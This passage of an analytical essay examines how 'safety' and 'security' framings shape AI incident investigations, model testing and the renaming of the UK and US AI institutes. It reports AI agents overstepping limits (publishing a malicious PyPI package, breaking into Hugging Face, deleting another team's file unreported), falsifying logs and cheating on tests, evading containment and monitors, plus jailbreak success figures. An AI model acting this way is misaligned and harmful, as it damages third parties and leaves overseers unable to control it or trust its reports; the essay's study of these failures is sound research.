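The most troubling of Anthropic's cases shows what each discipline can contribute. While looking for a way into its fictional target, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. So it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

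| What went wrong | Who would look for it | Repair | What the repair would miss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: the test had an internet connection that the instructions ruled out | Reliability engineers, who compare a set-up with its specification, and system safety engineers, who study how organisations communicate | Check every connection before a run, and tell the model which systems are in scope | Tests in which someone has opened the connection on purpose |
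| Containment: no second barrier stopped the model when the configuration was wrong | Security engineers | Block outside traffic by default and add independent barriers | Bad conduct by agents that need outside access |
| Conduct: the model published the package despite signs that PyPI was real | Alignment researchers | Train and test models to stop when they may do harm | Situations that nobody thought to test |
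| Monitoring: nobody noticed during the run | Security staff who watch for intrusions, and system safety engineers, who ask what feedback a controller receives | Watch runs live and give someone the power to stop them | Very fast harm, and harm that the monitor accepts as harmless |

The configuration fault resembles the missing requirement on the Mars Polar Lander. The test machines could all work normally while two organisations held different beliefs about the connection. An analyst using STPA would treat Anthropic's staff as controllers who believed the connection was closed and received no feedback to correct that belief. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* had recommended this kind of analysis for AI seven months earlier.

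AISI's tests show why fixing the configuration is not enough. The staff had intentionally allowed internet access, so the setup would have passed a check against the specification, but the same model misbehaved there too.

Researchers disagree most about conduct, partly because it is the hardest of the four to establish. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' calendars showed 2026. It needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the email sign-up before finding a provider that did not require one. A human tester would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

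In July Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task.) It reasoned that the models had believed their instructions. By September its researchers had restarted the recorded run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then withdrew its first account and described two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

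The researchers also simulated a faulty test that could be solved only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 percent. In a replica of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result is therefore weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

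Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that its environment was simulated.

Simple arithmetic suggests how the repairs combine. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, one in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake, and the model always finds it. If the model then does serious harm 80 percent of the time, the company should expect

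100,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 80 harmful runs.

A model that does harm 30 percent of the time would reduce this to 30. Better checks that leave only one connection in 10,000 open would reduce it to 8, and both together would reduce it to 3.

The multiplication is valid only if the model has no influence on whether the connection is open. That was roughly true at Anthropic, where people had left it open. At OpenAI the agents opened it themselves, and an agent that found a way out could tell the others, so the chance of containment failing depended on what the agents did and how many were trying. An engineer who estimated that chance from the company's past configuration mistakes would get a figure that was much too low, as in the fault tree where one attacker could both raise the pressure and disable the protection.

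### The system as its own adversary

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by asking whether anyone intended the harm. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, so by this test the break-in was an accident, but for Hugging Face it was an attack. On 16 July, before anyone had connected the break-in with OpenAI, the company reported an intrusion by an AI agent running on an unknown model (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Its chief executive called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" even after learning what had happened (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Willison's phrase "accidental cyberattack" is a contradiction under Lin and colleagues' definitions, but it describes the event well.

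One could try to save the definitions by asking about the agents' intent instead of OpenAI's. Sancho is probably right that the agents had no malice towards Hugging Face, but most burglars have none towards the people they steal from either. The agents planned the intrusion, divided up the work and often noted that they had no authority for it, which would be enough to call a person an intruder.

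For Mythos 5, the answer depends on whether the model believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic changed its assessment of that within two months. AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If intent decides whether an incident belongs to safety or security, staff may have to wait months to learn which department should handle it.

A more useful question is whether the source of the trouble adapts to the defences. The agents did, unlike noise on a telephone line. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the server, which erased their messages. By 8 July agents in new test runs had found another way to leave messages and another route to the internet. The agents also resembled Anderson's malicious user because they had legitimate access to the server. OpenAI had given them credentials to install software.

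By this measure, the Anthropic cases are closer to accidents. The models reached the internet through an open connection, without defeating any barrier. But at the companies they reached, they guessed weak passwords and looked for other ways in, so the owners of those systems needed protection against an adversary.

When the adversary is also one's own product, it may tamper with the evidence investigators rely on. Accident investigators usually trust instruments such as flight recorders, because the aircraft does not try to alter its own records. The agents at OpenAI tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scoring they expected. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These entries were small, obvious tests, but investigators could not be sure they had found them all.

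The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out, and they found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

The other difference is more hopeful, because a developer can retrain its model or decide not to use it, while a bank cannot retrain its burglars. OpenAI found that training had probably encouraged some of the behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training process rewarded them for it. A security team that only repaired the server would have left this cause in place, and an outside attacker could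 still have exploited the server in the same way if an alignment team had only changed the training.

### Confusion, haste or weak practice

The best evidence that confused ideas contributed comes from AISI. Its staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In other words, the staff expected alignment to provide some of the protection that should come from containment. Anyone who thinks of a model as simply "safe" could easily make this mistake. But AISI also gives a simpler explanation, which is that it had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

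People at OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They removed the access, blocked the vulnerable routes and let the tests resume on 7 July. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

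A narrow label seems to have hidden the hazard here. The responders treated the event as a security fault and repaired it without finding out why the agents had attacked the server. A broad category that covered both the fault and the agents' conduct might have helped, provided that someone had the job of investigating each. The people who had seen the message board already had the relevant knowledge, but they needed a way to reach those who could stop the tests, and precise definitions of safety and security would not have given them one.

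Vocabulary also did not cause the misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built its tests. They disagreed about whether the machines were connected to the internet, which either could have checked by trying to open a web page. OpenAI already monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs, but had not extended this to the tests that led to the break-in. All three organisations had also deliberately removed some of the filters that restrain models in ordinary use, to measure the models' full abilities. This was reasonable if the containment held.

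Loose language did little harm in some of the debate that followed. Sancho, a security researcher, put "AI safety" in his title and called his remedy "safety engineering", but readers could still tell that he meant permissions, isolation and monitoring. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, October 2026) describes a clash between two communities over how to control AI and who should judge whether it is safe, and agreeing on terms would not settle that clash.

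Haste and weak practice therefore explain most of what went wrong, though the assumption that a well-trained model needs less containment also contributed. This conclusion rests largely on what the organisations chose to publish about themselves. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Nobody outside the company has published an account of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. The staff's reasons might show that someone took "an AI safety test" to mean a test that was safe to run.

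OpenAI has since changed its rules for such decisions. When the most severe alerts arrive, the people responding should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not first have to decide whether the problem is one of safety or security.

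## Do merged terms misdirect testing?

People who test AI models have to decide in advance whether they are testing safety or security, because a measure of one may be useless for judging the other.

Suppose that a chatbot's safeguard against requests for help with weapons fails in 0.1 percent of attempts. If 1,000 people each make one such request out of curiosity, the company should expect about one bad answer, and the person who gets it will probably do nothing with it. Now suppose that one attacker makes all 1,000 attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

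1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or about 63 percent. After 5,000 attempts it is about 99 percent. The safeguard works exactly as well as before, but any bad answer now goes to someone who wanted it enough to ask 1,000 times.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats a request with small changes may get the same refusal every time, so 1,000 attempts could be no more likely to succeed than a handful. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The company can also limit attempts. If it closes an account after ten refusals, each account has about a 1 percent chance of success, and the attacker needs 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

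Gray Swan, a company that pays people to attack AI models, publishes how often the attacks succeed in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4 percent against the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success after about 231 attempts on the hardest model and about six on the easiest.

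Gray Swan's totals for 26 models suggest that real attackers depart far from this assumption. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8 percent succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, anyone who made the average number would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, did. Many of the others probably gave up early, and some participants were probably much more skilled than the rest. Anderson similarly warned in 1972 that the results of tiger teams depend on who is attacking. A company that fears skilled attackers should therefore look at what the best participants achieved, not the average.

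The same contest can also be reported in two very different ways. In one that Zou (2025) describes in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, people attacked 50 agents and caused about one rule violation in every 25 chats. About 96 percent of chats had no violation, but the attackers succeeded against every agent. Everyone in the contest was trying to cause a violation, so the 96 percent doesn't measure how the agents behave with honest users, though it may sound like a safety result. Zou warns that tests with a fixed list of attacks create a false sense of security, since real attackers change their methods when the first ones fail.

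### Two agents with the same score

An average success rate can also hide how much damage each failure does. Suppose two office agents each finish 99 percent of their tasks. The cautious agent stops when it can't finish and asks for help, which costs £20 of a colleague's time. The destructive agent deletes data when it can't finish, and recovering the data costs £5,000. Over 1,000 tasks each agent fails ten times, so the cautious agent costs its owner £200 and the destructive agent £50,000. To do as little damage as the cautious agent, the destructive one would have to fail only once in 25,000 tasks, a success rate of 99.996 percent.

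A manager can still use the completion rate to estimate how often someone will have to step in, but it is misleading as a measure of safety.

Some destructive actions don't count as failures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A test that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

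Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by severity. About 41 percent involved no real damage, 38 percent a loss that the user could recover, 17 percent a loss that was hard to recover, and 3.4 percent irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to report dramatic failures, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often agents do serious damage. But the range of reported harm is a good reason to record severity separately from frequency, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their reliability metrics.

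### Safety scores that follow ability

Researchers have also found that some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked a range of popular tests for this in *Safetywashing*. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models, and they used it to calculate each model's capability score.

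The next step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and to calculate how closely the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula for this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists, every d is zero and ρ is 1. If the top two swap places, Σd² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the order is completely reversed, ρ is −1.

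Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5 percent, and the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts; researchers use it to study how people could supervise very capable AI | 89% |
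| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a measure of alignment | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans and transplants | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

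More capable models scored better on ETHICS, a test of ethical knowledge, but worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. The developer of a more capable model could therefore truthfully report a better or worse "safety" score, depending on which test it chose.

Sometimes a single metric mixes two properties. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time when it gives 90 percent confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Take two perfectly calibrated models that answer yes-or-no questions. A model that is always 90 percent confident, and right 90 percent of the time, scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is always 60 percent confident, and right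 60 percent of the time, scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The first model gets the better score because it is more accurate, although both are equally well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent across language models, while another measure, which isolates calibration, correlated at only 20 percent.

Ren and colleagues' best example of a misleading label comes from BBQ, a test of bias. It contains ambiguous questions, which can reveal prejudice, and unambiguous ones, which its creators included only for comparison. Only scores on the unambiguous questions rose with capability (a correlation of 77 percent). According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on those questions as a safety measure.

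A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If a hospital's new model recommends fewer wrong doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer, and the hospital has no reason to care whether safety researchers deserve the credit. But a foundation that pays for safety research wants to know whether its money achieved something that a larger model would not have achieved anyway. It can use Ren and colleagues' method to find out. Ren and colleagues also point out that greater ability can make accidents less likely while making misuse more harmful.

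These correlations describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that agents' accuracy had risen much faster than their reliability, so at least some measures of dependability do not rise in step with ability.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found the opposite mix-up, in which bad conduct inflated a measure of ability. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. They cheated by finding published solutions online or reading the answers in the test's own files. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

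Earlier audits had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST found it in 0.3 percent of its records from a similar test. NIST cautioned that its figures showed what its tool had detected and were not absolute claims about any model. Testers who read a pass rate as a measure of skill had not checked how the models passed, and the word "safety" had nothing to do with that confusion.

### What a word count can show

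Word counts also offer evidence that developers neglect security. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security". All five appeared in general remarks, not discussions of AI security. The researchers concluded that security thinking is often marginal in reports on language models.

The count proves very little about what developers test. If developers call one component the "safety model" and mention it 50 times, they add 50 to the count for "safety" without testing anything. They could also describe months of attacks as "red teaming", the usual term for tests in which people play the attacker, and never write "security".

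Gray Swan's site shows how misleading such a count could be. Gray Swan calls all its benchmarks safety tests and lists "security" as only one of nine risk areas. But its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons use deliberate attacks, so they are security tests, and a reader who searched for "security" would miss them. The broad label does little harm, though, because each result comes with a short description of what was measured.

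Qi and colleagues also say that the reports seldom discuss models' weaknesses to attack systematically. This claim is more important, and one could test it by listing which attacks each developer tried, whether the attackers could adapt, and how often the attacks succeeded.

### Accuracy in place of safety

Kroll, Smart and colleagues argued in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) that the AI industry routinely treats good scores on accuracy measures and benchmarks as evidence of safety. The title adapts *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book, which criticised car makers for treating crashes as the fault of individual drivers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a program separates two groups. It is the chance that the program scores a random member of the group it is looking for higher than a random member of the other group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and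 perfect separation gives 1.

One of their cases is a program that American health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But less is spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other $6,000 because she finds it harder to see a doctor. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her lower. If its developers test how well it identifies patients who cost more than $8,000, they could get an AUC of 1. That score would be correct, but it would not measure how well the program finds those who most need care.

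Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues write that the company told regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the new aircraft. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and two fatal crashes followed.

In other cases in the paper, people ignored a good test. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. Better vocabulary would not have helped, because the bank had tested for the right risk and did not like the result.

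Kroll and colleagues chose their cases from disasters, so we cannot use the cases to estimate how often a system with good test scores is dangerous. The cases do show that such systems exist, which is enough to support the paper's more careful claim that good model scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety on their own. This is Leveson's argument about parts that all meet their specifications, applied to the numbers AI companies publish.

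### The dispute over jailbreaks

People also disagree about what a successful jailbreak means. Critics of jailbreak research have pointed out that when someone tricked a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions were often naive and impractical. They argued that breaking the safeguard caused no safety problem if the answer could not help anyone hurt people.

Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is an important part of the system, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure, whatever the model then writes. They think researchers should study attacks on safeguards separately from the harm that follows, because the same weakness could be much more dangerous once models are more capable.

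These positions are compatible. The critics are right that a company with limited time should not treat every rude or useless answer as an emergency, especially since stricter safeguards also block more honest requests from chemists and doctors. But a harmless answer now is no reason to trust the safeguard later, as Qi and colleagues argue. Their prediction is less certain than the lock example suggests, because developers can replace a safeguard when they release a stronger model, and the new one may not have the same weakness.

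The harmless answers are less typical than they were. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). In under 12 hours each, testers obtained plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the services and plans for attacks on the electricity grid from the other two. The GAO judged that the plans were feasible and would cause real harm.

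This counters the claim that broken safeguards lead only to useless answers. It doesn't show how much the AI added, because a determined person might have made a similar plan with an ordinary search engine. To find out, testers could give the same task to two groups, only one of which has the AI, and compare their plans.

Developers have started to rate jailbreaks in ways that account for both sides of the dispute. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreak severity. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security engineers use to rate flaws in ordinary software, and was drafting it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own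 rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use. The first criterion concerns harm outside the system, and the other two concern the safeguard.

A single overall rating could still bring the confusion back, because a jailbreak that anyone can use to get a useless answer might score the same as a difficult one that reveals something dangerous. It is also unclear who should decide the rating. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI reports and set their own timetables for fixing them.

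FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is easier to interpret than a break rate because it accounts for attackers trying again. But it may fall quickly once someone publishes a method that works.

### Whether a model can be safe

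Kapoor and Narayanan, who called the 2026 break-ins primarily a security story, had argued two years earlier that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the difference lies in how the email is later used. They concluded that testing the model alone cannot establish whether it is safe, and that defences against misuse belong mainly elsewhere, for example in the filters that email providers use to catch fraud. Kroll and colleagues likewise object to treating risk as a property of the model rather than of its use.

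This argument holds for the email, and for the fraudster who asked a chatbot for a polite letter to pensioners. It is less convincing when the danger lies in rare knowledge. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus is riskier than one that can't, whoever is using it. Testers can measure that ability even though actual harm also depends on what the user does, just as furniture makers can measure how easily a sofa's foam burns even though a fire depends on someone dropping a cigarette.

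GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) supports a division of labour among safeguards at three levels. Developers can change the model, by removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse harmful requests. They can control how people use it, by monitoring use and limiting access. They can also test it before release to decide on what terms to offer it. A company that lets anyone download a model gives up most of its control over use, so the model's properties matter more. Tests of a model are therefore worth doing, but a developer who reports one should say what else has to work for people to be safe.

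### Two results from December 2026

Test results for the same model can easily seem to conflict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. At the start of December, Gray Swan reported that Astra cheated less than any other agent it had tested. The same week, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network. A newspaper could have used the first result to call Astra the safest model in the world and the second to call it the most dangerous. Both results can be true because the first test measured how much the model cheats and the second measured its ability to break into networks.

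Gray Swan tested how agents behave when nobody is attacking them. It gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, repeated each version five times, and counted the runs in which an agent cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scored it. Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. This tests alignment, and also safety in the narrow sense, because cheating can destroy other people's files.

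The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so the cheating may be concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the others, would also score 0.2/25 = 0.8 percent. A company whose work resembled that scenario should expect a cheating rate much higher than 0.8 percent.

The cheating rate also doesn't measure how well the model resists attackers. Gray Swan tests this separately, and found that a single attempt broke Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse 1.4 percent of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. By contrast, with a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, the agent would cheat about once in 100 ordinary tasks.

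Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning sign for more important ones. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for cheating by probing the systems around them. But a low cheating score on minor tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour on important ones, because an agent with little to gain from cheating in a test may have much more to gain elsewhere.

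AISI's result measures offensive capability. Its network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This is good evidence of ability on this network, because even with a true success rate of 78 percent, Astra would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

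But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. The test therefore does not measure how hard it is to misuse the public version or whether the model would attack anyone without instructions.

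Switching the safeguards off was still sensible because it showed what an attacker might be able to do after breaking them, or with a similar model that has none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice was suitable because it depends on what such models can do, not on how well OpenAI guards this one.

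### Matching claims to tests

A developer who calls a model "safe" might be making any of the claims below, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test that would support it | Result that people could mistake for support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dependably finishes ordinary tasks | Repeat typical tasks many times under varied conditions, and check how the agent finished them | A high pass rate that includes cheating |
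| The agent does little harm when it fails | Run it in a copy of the real system, and record the severity of every failure and side effect | A completion rate of 99% |
| The agent stays within its limits when nobody is attacking | Give it tasks in which cheating would pay, and inspect its actions | The agent's own account of what it did |
| The safeguards resist attackers | Let skilled attackers adapt, and report the attempts and money they needed | A low failure rate on a fixed list of harmful requests |
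| An attacker who broke the safeguards would gain little | Switch the safeguards off, and compare what people can do with and without the model | A high refusal rate |
| The new model is safer for reasons other than greater ability | Compare models of similar ability, and report how closely the safety score follows ability | A higher score on a safety benchmark |
| The model is safe to use in a particular hospital | Analyse the hazards there, then run a supervised trial with the hospital's staff and patients | A high AUC |

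## Do merged terms misdirect money, remits and responsibility?

Testers who know what they want to claim about a model can usually find a suitable test, but in a government institute, ministers decide what the testers should look for, how much they can spend and what the institute is called. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. If names influence what institutions do, we might expect the change to have affected what the two institutes went on to test, fund and publish.

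### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first global AI Safety Summit. The founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both safety and security in scope. Mentioning security wasn't strictly necessary because, according to Rough's briefing for members of Parliament, *AI safety* (2026), the government had interpreted "AI safety" as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

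Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said "Security" reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

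Hogarth's claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the founding paper listed four areas for early testing, and one of them included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The AI Security Institute's new *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 according to the trade association techUK (2025), keeps most of the original plan.

| Area in the 2023 plan | What happened to it after the renaming |
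|---|---|
| Help for people who want to do harm, for example with cybercrime or weapons | Continued under three headings: cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse |
| Harm to society, including manipulation, psychological effects and discrimination | Continued as "societal resilience" and "human influence", but ministers took out bias |
| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Continued |
| Loss of human control over AI | Continued as "autonomous systems", with research on alignment and control |

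The team on autonomous systems studies whether developers can keep control of their models. It maps the risks with fault trees and STPA, two of the best-known methods of safety engineering, even though the team belongs to a body with "security" in its name.

The AI Security Institute also funds research on alignment. Its *Our priority research areas* invites projects to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", or to design systems that never try to. By February 2026 this programme had chosen 60 projects, and the AI Security Institute (2026) put its total funding at £27 million, including money from partners. Most researchers would call this work AI safety. In its 2025–26 accounts, DSIT still described the institute's subject as "AI safety and security research".

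### A narrower remit or a new label

The critics expected a bigger change. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, thought the government was shifting from safety to national security. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI. Both were reacting to an announcement, before anyone could see what the institute would do. They were right that something had been dropped, but the work on loss of control and manipulation has continued.

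Kyle had signalled that it would. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the government could not ignore them. He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its makers claim.

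This reply is reasonable but may leave a gap. The competition supports new ways of reducing bias, whereas the institute tests leading models before their release. If a new model treated women's job applications worse than men's, the people in government with early access would no longer be responsible for looking for it. It is hard to say how much Britain lost by this, because the founding paper set out only what the institute would "likely" test. If the staff had done little on bias by February 2025, Kyle could truthfully say that the work would not change even as he removed bias from the remit.

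Some of the change was certainly in the labels. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quotes Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting software flaws. He observed that some British safety work appeared to be continuing, such as preventing AI from generating images of child sexual abuse. The government had just cited that work as a reason for calling the institute a security institute.

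The institute's budget doesn't show whether the renaming affected its funding, because the published plan begins with the financial year after the change. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a fall of 9 percent before inflation, to "maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. Spread evenly over the same four years, this would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £90 million a year. The agent break-ins of that summer are a more likely reason for the increase than the name ministers had chosen 20 months earlier.

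A White House decision probably affected the institute's work more than the name did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill under either name. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it in October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

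The effect of the new name would be hard to separate from that of the narrower remit, because Kyle announced both in the same speech. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. A researcher could classify what each institute published before and after February 2025, and check whether work on bias fell further in Britain than in countries that kept the word "safety". No published study appears to have done this. If work on bias did fall in Britain, Kyle's instruction to stop focusing on it would be enough to explain the fall.

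The name may still indirectly affect which proposals people think are worth writing, even after the minister who chose it has left. Staff who want to study alignment can describe a misaligned model as a danger to collective security, as their call for research does, but it would be much harder to make that argument for studying biased hiring software. This effect is plausible, but nobody has documented it at the institute.

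### The American renaming

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

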